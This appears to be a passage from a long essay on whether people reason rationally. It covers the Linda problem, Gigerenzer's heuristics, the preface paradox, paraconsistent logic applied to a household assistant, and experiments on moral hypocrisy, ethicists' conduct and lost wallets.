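The conversational explanation also fails for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which avoided the word "probability" altogether. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students could bet on the sequence RGRRR or on GRGRRR, and would win 25 dollars if their choice came up. From any given roll, the chances of the two sequences are

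RGRRR: 2/3 × (1/3)<sup>4</sup> = 2/243, or 0.8 per cent

GRGRRR: (2/3)<sup>2</sup> × (1/3)<sup>4</sup> = 4/729, or 0.5 per cent.

The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one would lose. But it has a higher proportion of green and looks more like what the die would produce. Of the students playing for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence.

A group of practising physicians did no better on questions about their own subject. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who were asked, 60 said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, so misreading doesn't explain the result. So the wording of the Linda problem probably inflates the error rate a good deal, but people do make the underlying mistake.

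### Can people fail their own standards?

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2012), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show people to be irrational. He drew on a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence but still knows the grammar of her language. Linguists work out that grammar from the sentences native speakers find acceptable, so it would make no sense for them to conclude that all native speakers have the grammar wrong.

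Cohen made the same argument about reasoning. We justify rules of logic and probability by showing that they fit our considered intuitions about which inferences are acceptable. If the rules come from human intuition, experimenters can't use them to show that human competence is defective. When people fail a test, they may have made a mistake in applying what they know, or may never have learned some mathematics, or the experimenter may have applied the wrong rule. Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) published his article with 29 commentaries, including one each by Kahneman and Tversky.

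Some evidence supports him. *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) contrasts people's poor record at producing logical conclusions with their impressive ability to recognise them. We would expect roughly this pattern if people had the competence but often failed to use it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of physicians the errors they had made, most of the physicians seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

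But people can also fail to recognise the valid argument when they are shown it. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments about Linda. One said she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because some bank tellers are not feminists. The other said she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more. Although the second argument is invalid, 65 per cent of the students found it more convincing.

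Cohen can reply that these students would change their minds after more reflection. That may be true, but it makes "competence" a weak claim, because people could have it and still get most such problems wrong all their lives. It is also unclear whose reflection counts. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, after thinking about it. If a person's own reflection sets the standard, the fallacy is valid reasoning for these people. Experts could set the standard instead, but then ordinary people can fall short of it, and experiments can show that they do.

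### How much rationality does having beliefs require?

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett had a different reason to think that people must be largely rational. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. To work out what a sentence means, she has to know what the speaker believes, but to learn what he believes, she has to understand his sentences. She therefore has to assume that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of him. If he says the same words whenever it rains, she supposes that they are about rain. This assumption is called the principle of charity. Davidson thought that if we could not make sense of a creature as largely consistent and correct, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs at all.

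We can predict a chess program's next move by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. In his view, something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

Neither argument can require perfect rationality, or nobody would have any beliefs. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. The boy may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has handed over 13 cents, but each explanation implies other mistakes that he may not make. Dennett accepted that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believes about the change. The method can fail for one transaction and still work for his other dealings with customers.

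In 1986 Christopher Cherniak proposed a lower standard, that to have beliefs a person must draw some of the inferences that follow from them but need not draw them all. Students who get the Linda problem wrong easily meet this standard. An experimenter can say exactly what they got wrong because they understood the words, knew what bank tellers do and saw that Linda's past suited a feminist. Richard Grandy had suggested in 1973 that interpreters should take a person's beliefs and desires to be related in much the way their own are. On this principle, an interpreter can expect a stranger to make familiar human errors.

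These arguments rule out people who are wrong about nearly everything, since we could not identify their mistakes. But they don't establish how many mistakes a person can make before we should stop crediting him with beliefs, and most people could still fail a particular kind of problem.

### Simple rules in an uncertain world

Gerd Gigerenzer has been Kahneman and Tversky's most persistent critic. In *The rationality wars*, his personal history of the dispute, Gigerenzer (2024) denies that logic and probability theory set the standard for every decision. He relies on Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as roulette, a person knows everything that could happen and what would follow from each choice. A firm launching a new kind of product is in a large world, where it doesn't know all of this. Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory,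 thought his theory applied only to small worlds.

Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics often do better in large worlds. With one of them, take-the-best, a person compares two options on the most informative clue and moves to the next clue only if the options tie. Suppose someone is guessing which of two cities is larger. A city gets 4 points for being a capital, 2 for having a major football club and 1 for having a university. If one city is a capital and the other has both the club and the university, the capital wins by 4 to 3. Each clue outweighs all the later ones combined, so someone who stops at the first difference gets the same answer as someone who adds up every point. Gigerenzer's group found that when the importance of the clues falls this steeply, no rule that adds up weighted clues can predict better than take-the-best.

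A simple rule can even predict better than a complicated one. A model with many adjustable parts will partly fit accidents in the data it learned from, and so predict new cases less well. The simple rule may have more bias, but its predictions change less from one sample to the next. Gigerenzer reports data sets on which simple rules predicted as well as standard machine-learning methods, or better.

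He also doubts that inconsistency does people much harm. He and two colleagues found more than 100 studies that reported intransitive choices, but no evidence that anyone had become a money pump. This supports his view less than it seems to, because researchers who record choices between gambles rarely follow the participants' finances afterwards. The Dutch experiment described earlier also found that more consistent people tended to be wealthier.

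The success of simple rules in large worlds also does little to excuse the errors at Harvard. The medical question did not state how often the test catches the disease, but every possibility was known, since a person is either ill or healthy and tests either positive or negative. That makes it a small world by Gigerenzer's definition, which allows for some unknown probabilities. He has to defend the people who got such questions wrong with other arguments, about the wording and about what probability means.

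### Who gets the answers right?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that both sides paid too little attention to differences between people. If errors were only random slips, a person's score on one task should not predict her score on another. If the experimenters had chosen the wrong standard, better reasoners would have no obvious reason to agree with it.

In a 2000 paper, Stanovich and West reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, gave the textbook answer more often on many tasks, including the Linda problem. Students who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views also did better than others of similar ability. On some problems about base rates, however, students with higher scores were no more likely to give the textbook answer, so the pattern does not support every standard experimenters have used.

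Ability seems to help mainly when people can see that there is something to check. In 2008 Stanovich and West found that several biases, including framing and anchoring effects, had little to do with ability when each person saw only one version of a question. Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this. When they placed the two critical statements of the Linda problem in a list of eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, hardly fewer than the 89 per cent of students with no training in statistics. The graduate students in the table above, who had fewer distracting statements, did far better than the untrained students who made the same ratings.

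A defender of Hertwig and Gigerenzer could say that more able students are better at guessing that the examiner means mathematical probability. The correlation can't rule that out in the Linda problem, though the explanation is less natural for problems like the die one. Either way, an error that some people regularly avoid can't be a fixed feature of human thought.

### The cost of thinking

Careful thought takes time and attention, so avoiding every error may not be worth the effort. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this idea in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis. A resource-rational person uses whichever method gives the highest value of

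expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

In anchoring, for example, a shopper might estimate the value of a keyboard by starting from a suggested price and adjusting it. Suppose the suggestion is 64 dollars too low, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. She doesn't know exactly how far off she is, but she knows roughly how much another step would help. She loses 1 point for every dollar of error and 3 points for every step she takes. The first four steps save 32, 16, 8 and 4 points, so each is worth taking. The fifth would save only 2 points, so she stops with an estimate that is still 4 dollars too low.

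If the suggestion had been too high, she would have stopped too high for the same reason. Her estimates therefore lean towards the anchor every time, even though she has made the best use of her effort. The model also predicts that the bias grows when the penalty for each step is larger. If each step loses her 10 points, she stops after two steps and her estimate is 16 dollars off. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found that people did stay closer to the anchor when the penalty for taking time was high, and adjusted further when the penalty for errors was high.

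Critics object that a theorist who is free to choose the penalties for time and errors can make any behaviour look rational. In the example, a shopper who stops 16 dollars short is rational if each step carries a penalty of between 8 and 16 points, and one who never moves from the suggested price is rational if the penalty is more than 32. Since some penalty fits each possible stopping point, we cannot judge from a single estimate whether she reasoned well. The theory can fail a test only if researchers measure the penalties separately, or estimate them from one task and then use the same figures to predict behaviour in another. The 2018 experiments partly address this, because the researchers themselves varied the penalties for time and errors. For many other biases, nobody has done the equivalent.

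Samuels and colleagues raise a related objection to the claim that the mind is as good as its limits allow. If all our ways of reasoning were already the best possible, we could not improve them, yet Gigerenzer has spent years teaching people to reason better. A supporter of resource rationality could answer that the teaching gives people a method they didn't have. But then calling someone resource-rational only means that she did well with the methods she knew.

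### What is left to disagree about

Samuels and colleagues think much of the dispute is about rhetoric. Some writers have called human beings "uniformly probability-blind", while Gigerenzer has written that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality". Apart from these slogans, Kahneman and Tversky hold that people often break the rules of probability and Gigerenzer holds that they often follow them, and both claims can be true. Gigerenzer's own advice to state problems in terms of frequencies implies that people get something wrong without it.

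Samuels and colleagues identify three remaining disputes. The first is whether problems like the one at Harvard have a single right answer. The second is whether Kahneman and Tversky defined heuristics such as representativeness precisely enough to explain anything. The third is whether probability applies to single events at all. Some statisticians hold that it describes only how often something happens in a series, in which case no statement about Linda alone can break the rules of probability. Samuels and colleagues answer that the correct response to the question about Linda would then be "Huh?". If people found the question meaningless, we would expect their answers to be scattered, but most people make the same choice.

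Gigerenzer replies that these philosophers "missed the very point", because the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning, not how much of it people do. He is right that agreement on error rates can't show which standard is correct. But two of the three disputes on the philosophers' list are also about the correct standard, so the two sides are closer than he suggests. The response-time experiments described earlier don't settle that question either, because they can't show whether placing extra value on certainty is a mistake.

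*Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism*, which cites Gigerenzer's essay, contrasts his view with that of the economist Vernon Smith. Gigerenzer looks for rationality in the fit between a person's heuristics and the natural environment, whereas Smith looks for it in the ability of markets to combine knowledge scattered among many people. If Smith is right, a group can reach sensible results through its institutions even when its members reason poorly, and experiments on individuals will not show this.

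Some of the disagreement about human nature concerns what teaching can change. Gigerenzer taught 1,000 gynaecologists to use frequencies. Before the lesson, about 80 per cent could not work out what a positive mammogram meant for a woman's chance of having breast cancer. After an hour's teaching, almost all could. Samuels and colleagues report a similar improvement without teaching, with 76 per cent of people answering the Harvard question correctly when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote it in terms of numbers of people. Kahneman, by contrast, said that changing an intuition takes an enormous amount of practice. Both may be right, since a doctor can learn to translate percentages into numbers of patients even if her first intuition about the percentages does not improve.

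This makes it hard to call any one of these errors essential to human beings. People's need for shortcuts is harder to escape, because some problems are too large for any mind or machine to work through completely. Gigerenzer's example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of towns. With n towns there are (n − 1)!/2 routes, which is 12 for five towns and 181,440 for ten. For 61 towns, there are more routes than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Better teaching can change which shortcuts people use, and so which mistakes they make, but people will always need shortcuts.

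## Can a reasonable person hold contradictory beliefs?

None of the physicians defended their errors about probability when Tversky and Kahneman pointed them out. Other contradictions are harder to give up. A careful author is the standard example of a person who has good grounds for each of her beliefs but sees clearly that they cannot all be true.

### The paradox of the preface

In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the errors in the book were not their fault. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that when authors sincerely admit to such errors, as they often do, it creates a puzzle. An author believes each statement in her book. She also knows that readers found mistakes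 in her earlier books, so she believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Makinson used no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why the author is being sensible. Suppose her book makes 100 claims and she is 99 per cent sure of each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that all of them are true is

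0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

She should therefore be about 63 per cent sure that the book contains an error. In a book with 500 such claims, the chance that all are true falls below 1 per cent. In practice, errors often cluster, for example when an author relies on one bad source, which would make a perfect book somewhat more likely.

In 1965, Makinson tentatively answered that we can judge either a single belief or a whole set of beliefs. On this view, each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set is not. To make the set rational she must change something, yet she has no particular reason to withdraw any claim in the book, and withdrawing the preface would be arrogant. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

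### Giving up the rule that joins beliefs

The author's beliefs conflict, but she does not yet believe any single statement that contradicts itself. For that she needs a further rule, that anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". The philosopher Henry Kyburg had attacked this rule in 1961, using a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. If 99 per cent confidence is enough for belief, someone may believe of each ticket that it will lose. The rule would then allow her to believe that every ticket will lose, which she knows is false.

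Kyburg therefore dropped the rule. He thought a rational person could hold beliefs that can't all be true, as long as no single belief is impossible by itself. Silva's survey of the debate, *The Lockean Thesis*, explains why many philosophers find this view attractive. Each added claim adds a risk of error, so 12 independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 28 per cent chance of all being true. Under the rule, someone who believes each of the 12 must also believe that all 12 are true, which is probably false.

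But much ordinary argument relies on combining beliefs. A critic who shows that three of your opinions clash expects you to give one up, but if inconsistency is acceptable, you could keep all three. The encyclopedia suggests that Kyburg could reply that inconsistency is tolerable when spread over many beliefs, but not when confined to a few.

Probability theory supports this reply. The probabilities of several statements add up to the number of them we should expect to be true. If three statements can't all be true, at most two are, so their probabilities can add up to no more than 2, and nobody can reasonably be more than two-thirds sure of all three. The author has 101 beliefs, counting the one in the preface, so her limit is 100. She is 99% sure of each of the 100 claims in her book and 63% sure of the one in the preface, which gives a total of (100 × 0.99) + 0.63 = 99.63, within the limit.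 Someone with three opinions that can't all be true usually can't defend them this way.

Roy Sorensen's example of a logic exam is harder for Kyburg to accommodate. A student has to pick 100 truths from a list of logical truths and contradictions. She believes each of her answers, but modestly believes that at least one is wrong. If she is right, at least one of her answers is a contradiction, and she believes it. If all her answers are correct, her modest belief denies a logical truth, so that belief is a contradiction. Either way, she believes something that could not be true, which Kyburg's view forbids, yet she seems as reasonable as the author.

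### Replacing belief with degrees of belief

David Christensen argued in a 2004 book that logic governs degrees of confidence, which should obey the laws of probability, and does not directly govern all-or-nothing belief. An author who is 99 per cent sure of each claim and 63 per cent sure that there is an error somewhere obeys those laws.

*Putting Logic in its Place* (Talbott, 2005), a review of Christensen's book of the same name, retells Christensen's example of a historian whose two colleagues check facts more carefully than he does. The historian is sure that even their new books contain errors. A society offers a large cash prize for any new history book in which nobody finds a mistake within a year. If he had to believe everything that followed from the claims in his own book, he would have to believe it was free of errors and expect to win the prize. He might then turn down a good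 deal on a used car because he expected to afford his dream car soon. Since that would be foolish, Christensen concludes that rationality does not require people to believe everything their beliefs imply.

Talbott replies that Christensen's standard has a similar problem. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. On Christensen's view, someone who knows the definition of pi ought to be almost certain of its trillionth digit without looking it up, but a sensible person would give each of the ten digits an equal chance. Experiments like the Linda problem also show that people's degrees of confidence break the laws of probability even in simple cases. A psychologist who knew this evidence would be foolish to insist that his own degrees of confidence were perfectly consistent.

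Degrees of belief do seem to describe the author's state of mind best, since she was never certain of every claim. Talbott's objection shows only that people will not have perfectly consistent degrees either. He mentions a weaker standard that would require people to respect only the short and simple consequences of the laws of probability. That would excuse ignorance about pi but still count the Linda answers as mistakes.

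### Beliefs that never meet

Some people know that their beliefs conflict, but others don't notice because they never consider the conflicting beliefs together. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs therefore put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, too far to be roughly parallel.

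Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He could draw conclusions within a fragment, but he didn't combine premises from different ones, so he never believed the three statements as a single claim. Once he put them together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

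Later philosophers have used fragmentation to explain many cases where a person has information for one purpose but not another. For example, someone may be able to drive to a friend's house but unable to give a visitor directions. Some also suggest that people could hardly do without it. Our senses give us beliefs immediately and are sometimes wrong, so it may be safer if a false belief does not affect all our other beliefs at once.

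That may make it reasonable to have a divided mind, but it doesn't make every contradiction reasonable. Lewis was wrong about the street and had good reason to change his mind as soon as he noticed. Without independent evidence about which situations bring out which beliefs, the theory can also be made to fit any behaviour, a problem it shares with resource rationality.

### Could a contradiction be true?

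In all these cases, at least one of the person's beliefs is false. Dialetheism, a view that Graham Priest and Richard Routley named in 1981, holds that some contradictions are true. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true, so dialetheists conclude that it is both. The standard objection is that a contradiction implies every other statement, so a single true contradiction would make everything true. Dialetheists reject the rules of logic that lead to this result. Lewis was certain that no truth could have a true negation, though he admitted that he could not defend this to someone who doubted it. Dialetheists accept only particular contradictions, each on its own merits. Even if they are right about the liar sentence, their argument gives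 no reason to think that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia, and it would not excuse most people's conflicting opinions.

### From a contradiction to anything

A contradiction that does a person no harm can make a program useless if the program stores people's statements as premises and applies classical logic, the kind in most textbooks. Suppose Anna tells her household assistant on Monday that she wants the heating on at night, and on Tuesday that she doesn't. The program stores both statements without their dates. Let A be "Anna wants the heating on at night" and let B be any statement at all, such as "Anna wants to sell her house". The program can then reason as follows:

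1. A (premise)
2. Not A (premise)
3. A or B (from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is)
4. B (from lines 2 and 3, because if A is false, B must be the true one)

The same four lines would prove that Anna does not want to sell her house, so the program could prove any answer to any question about her. Logicians now call this result explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, William of Soissons discovered the derivation in the twelfth century.

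A logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent. One way to block it is to reject the step to line 4, as a group of logicians in Cologne did in the late fifteenth century. Line 3 depended entirely on A, so if we also have "not A" as a premise and don't know which to trust, line 3 gives us no reason to believe B. Someone can adopt a paraconsistent logic without being a dialetheist, for example to reason from a database that contains a contradiction because somebody made a mistake. *Paraconsistent Logic* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which may be worth repairing, from an absurd one.

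Anyone who builds such a program will probably need this kind of protection. According to *Consistent subsets of inconsistent systems*, a large store of knowledge will almost inevitably pick up wrong data and become inconsistent if it runs for long enough, though much of its information remains useful.

### Three statements about meat

Dates would solve the problem with Anna's heating, because she may simply have changed her mind. Moral opinions are often harder to sort out. Suppose she tells the machine three things and means all of them:

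- S: Needless suffering is wrong.
- F: Farmed meat causes needless suffering.
- E: Eating farmed meat is not wrong.

If S means that it is wrong to cause needless suffering or to support a practice that causes it, and eating farmed meat counts as support, then S and F imply that eating farmed meat is wrong, which contradicts E. But any two of the statements are consistent with each other, so the machine would not find the conflict by checking them in pairs.

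Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, proposed reasoning from the maximal consistent subsets of such a collection. A subset is maximal consistent if it contains no contradiction, but adding any other statement from the collection would create one. Anna's opinions have three such subsets.

| She keeps | She gives up | What she must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| S and F | E | Eating farmed meat is wrong |
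| S and E | F | Farmed meat does not cause needless suffering |
| F and E | S | Supporting needless suffering is not always wrong |

Rescher and Manor call a conclusion a weak consequence if it follows from at least one of the subsets, and an inevitable consequence if it follows from all of them. Neither kind leads to explosion. No subset implies that Anna wants to sell her house, so the machine will not conclude that she does. If she also mentions that her brother is coming to dinner on Friday, the conflict about meat does not affect that statement, so it belongs to all three subsets and is an inevitable consequence.

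But the machine can't decide what to cook from either kind of conclusion. "Eating farmed meat is wrong" and "eating farmed meat is not wrong" are both weak consequences, so the machine would be left with the contradiction. The inevitable consequences are consistent, but the most the machine can infer from them about the three statements is that two are true and one is false. Even this depends on how Anna words her opinions. If she had put S and F into one sentence, "Needless suffering is wrong and farmed meat causes it", the machine would have two statements instead of three. One subset would then contain only E, and the machine could no longer infer that two of her opinions are true.

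Rescher and Manor therefore add a preference criterion, which selects some subsets over others. A designer can't just choose the largest, because all three contain two statements. *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment* (Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, 1993) studies methods that rank the individual statements by priority. Suppose S ranks highest. The first two subsets in the table both contain S, so the choice depends on whether F or E ranks next. If F does, the machine concludes that Anna should not eat farmed meat. If E does, it concludes that farmed meat does not cause needless suffering. It would be strange to settle a question about how animals live by how strongly Anna believes that eating them is acceptable.

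Anna can't consistently keep all three statements, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up, so she has to rank them on other grounds. Evidence about farms might show that F is false, and a moral argument might change her mind about S or E. She might also be using "needless" in two senses. If S is about suffering that serves no purpose, and F is about suffering that nobody needs for survival, all three statements can be true. Lewis recommends looking for this kind of ambiguity when a sentence seems both true and false.

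The machine could also ask Anna how sure she is of each statement. If she is 95 per cent sure of S, 60 per cent sure of F and 40 per cent sure of E, the total is 1.95, which is within the limit of 2, and E is the statement she doubts most. If she is 90 per cent sure of all three, the total is 2.7, so she has to lower her confidence by at least 70 percentage points in all. The laws of probability don't determine which statements she should be less sure of. Whether the machine should press her to decide is a separate question. If it does, her decision will give it information it could not have deduced from her earlier answers.

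## Do people act on the values they profess?

Suppose Anna resolves her conflict by deciding that eating farmed meat is wrong, and then orders a steak. Her opinions are now consistent, but her behavior contradicts them. A machine that learned from her statements would plan vegetarian dinners, while one that learned from her orders would book a steakhouse. Neither source would show whether the values learned from it were good. Like the embezzler, people can be logical without being good, so psychologists study goodness separately, by observing what people do when the right action requires a sacrifice.

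### Fairness that costs something

The psychologist Daniel Batson asked whether people want to be fair or only to look fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports experiments in which each participant divided two tasks, one with a reward and one dull, between themselves and someone else. When the instructions did not mention morality, 16 of 20 people gave themselves the rewarded task, though only one of them later called this moral.

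In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to assign the tasks. Ten of 20 people flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine winning would have been 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. About five should have lost, so roughly four seem to have lost and taken the better task anyway. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, calls the motive behind such behaviour moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. He reports considerable evidence of it and little evidence that people want to be moral for its own sake.

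These were small studies, and other researchers interpret them differently. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, a critique of Batson's experiments, points out that one person could gain only at the other's expense. Ordinary morality includes a norm of fairness but also allows some self-interest, so someone who takes the better task may be following a different norm. This is a reasonable defence of people who openly took the better task, but it works less well for those who chose to flip a coin and then ignored the result.

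It is also unclear whether the coin flippers fooled themselves. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) found that people can keep a good opinion of themselves by not comparing their behaviour with their moral standards. Sie (2015) thinks such self-deception shows how much people care about morality, since someone who didn't care would have nothing to hide from herself. But *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three later studies with 256 people, suggests that people know what they are doing. Participants decided how to split money with someone who had no say, and they would let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Other people may flip the coin hoping to win honestly, and look for an excuse only when they lose.

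### Do people who study ethics behave better?

If people behaved badly because they had not thought enough about right and wrong, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) suggest that moral reflection might improve conduct or have no effect on it. It might also lead people to adjust their principles to fit what they already do, or to discover moral truths that they then fail to act on.

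Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in five American states and received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They summarise the results in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014).

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
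| Correlation between views on voting and voting record | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between views on charity and reported giving | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Estimated correlation between views and conduct, all measures | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In all three groups, the correlation between stated views and conduct is much closer to 0 (no relationship) than to 1 (a perfect match). The differences between the groups on the combined measure are small enough to be due to chance.

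The figures on meat alone do not prove that any ethicist acted against their own view. The 37 per cent who ate it could all belong to the 40 per cent who did not call it bad, but only if nearly everyone in that group ate it that evening. Among professors outside philosophy, 81 per cent did not call it bad, and at most 56 per cent of those had eaten it. If ethicists without objections were no more likely to have eaten it, more than a fifth of the ethicists who objected must have eaten it too. Even those ethicists could say they objected to eating meat *regularly*.

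Schwitzgebel and Rust also combined 17 measures of conduct, from giving blood to leaving cups behind in conference rooms. They counted lapses in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. One measure went against the ethicists, as 8.5 per cent of ethics books that were off the shelf in academic libraries were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. Several of the measures test trivial or debatable norms, and they leave out important conduct, such as how people treat their children.

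People can also misreport their own conduct. When the researchers sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, those who said they answered at least 98 per cent of such emails answered about 64 per cent, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. These professors' self-reports would therefore give a machine too favourable a picture of their behaviour.

There is little sign that studying ethics improves conduct in general, but it may on particular issues. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), which repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, found that ethicists held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating accordingly.

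### How firmly do people hold the values they profess?

In all these comparisons, the researchers assume that a person's stated view is at least settled. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a conjuring trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

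The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper carrying some of the statements to the first page. When a person folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had marked 8 for forbidding surveillance now saw an 8 beside a statement in favour of permitting it. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

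People noticed 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they mentioned a suspicion only afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just marked. People noticed more reversals when their original ratings were strong, but they still missed 31 per cent when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

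These answers look a little like Converse's non-attitudes, but Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent current moral issues. They suggest that people may be more open to the other side than their ratings imply. A simpler explanation for some of the results is that a person who sees her own mark on a form has good reason to believe she made it, so she may look for the reasons she must have had. On complicated questions, she can probably find good reasons for either side. The experiment doesn't show which view she would have acted on a week later.

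### More money, more honesty

A much larger experiment gives a more favorable impression of people. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

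Someone who cares only about money should be less likely to contact a lost wallet's owner if it contains cash. On average, employees reported 40 per cent of wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in the other two. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested a larger sum.

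| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

People expect others to behave worse than this. The researchers asked 299 Americans and 279 academic economists to predict the three rates for the United States. The Americans' guesses averaged 73, 65 and 55 per cent, and the economists' averaged 69, 69 and 66 per cent.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. Fear of being caught seems a poor explanation, because the money had about the same effect whether or not there were security cameras or witnesses. When the researchers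 collected some of the wallets, they found more than 98 per cent of the cash still there.

The experiment tested employees at work, and Scientific American notes that it doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find themselves. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site on ethics, adds that the person handing in the wallet sets an honest example. The share of employees who contacted the owner ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, so in some countries most owners heard nothing. But many of the employees who didn't write may not have been stealing, since employees ignored even more of the wallets that had no money in them, and some people don't bother to write to a stranger because it is a nuisance.

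People in both the wallet and coin experiments may have wanted to think well of themselves. Someone with that motive can tell herself that a coin flip was unclear, but it is hard to describe keeping a stranger's $94 as innocent. We could then explain why people behaved so differently in the two experiments without deciding that they are good or bad in general.

### Weakness of will or hypocrisy

If Anna ordered the steak out of weakness of will, she really does value avoiding meat but failed to act on it. Aristotle compared this condition to a paralysed limb. If she is a hypocrite, her order shows what she wants, and her talk about animals serves some other purpose, such as impressing her friends. We can't tell which explanation is right from one dinner, but we might from her behaviour in other situations.

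| Situation | If her will is weak | If she is a hypocrite |
|---|---|---|
| She can commit herself in advance | She accepts, because it protects her from temptation | She avoids it, especially if nobody would know |
| Nobody can see what she orders | Secrecy changes little | She orders meat more often |
| Something equally tasty replaces the steak | She stops ordering meat | She stops too, so this tells us nothing |

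The people who accepted a coin only if they could fudge it failed the test in the first row, because a person who sincerely wants to be fair but fears temptation should prefer a coin she can't overrule. With the wallets, cameras had no effect, which counts against the idea that people merely wanted to impress others. It doesn't rule out that they wanted to impress themselves. Regret doesn't rule that out either, since a person can feel sincerely sorry about a lapse and still have arranged to be tempted.

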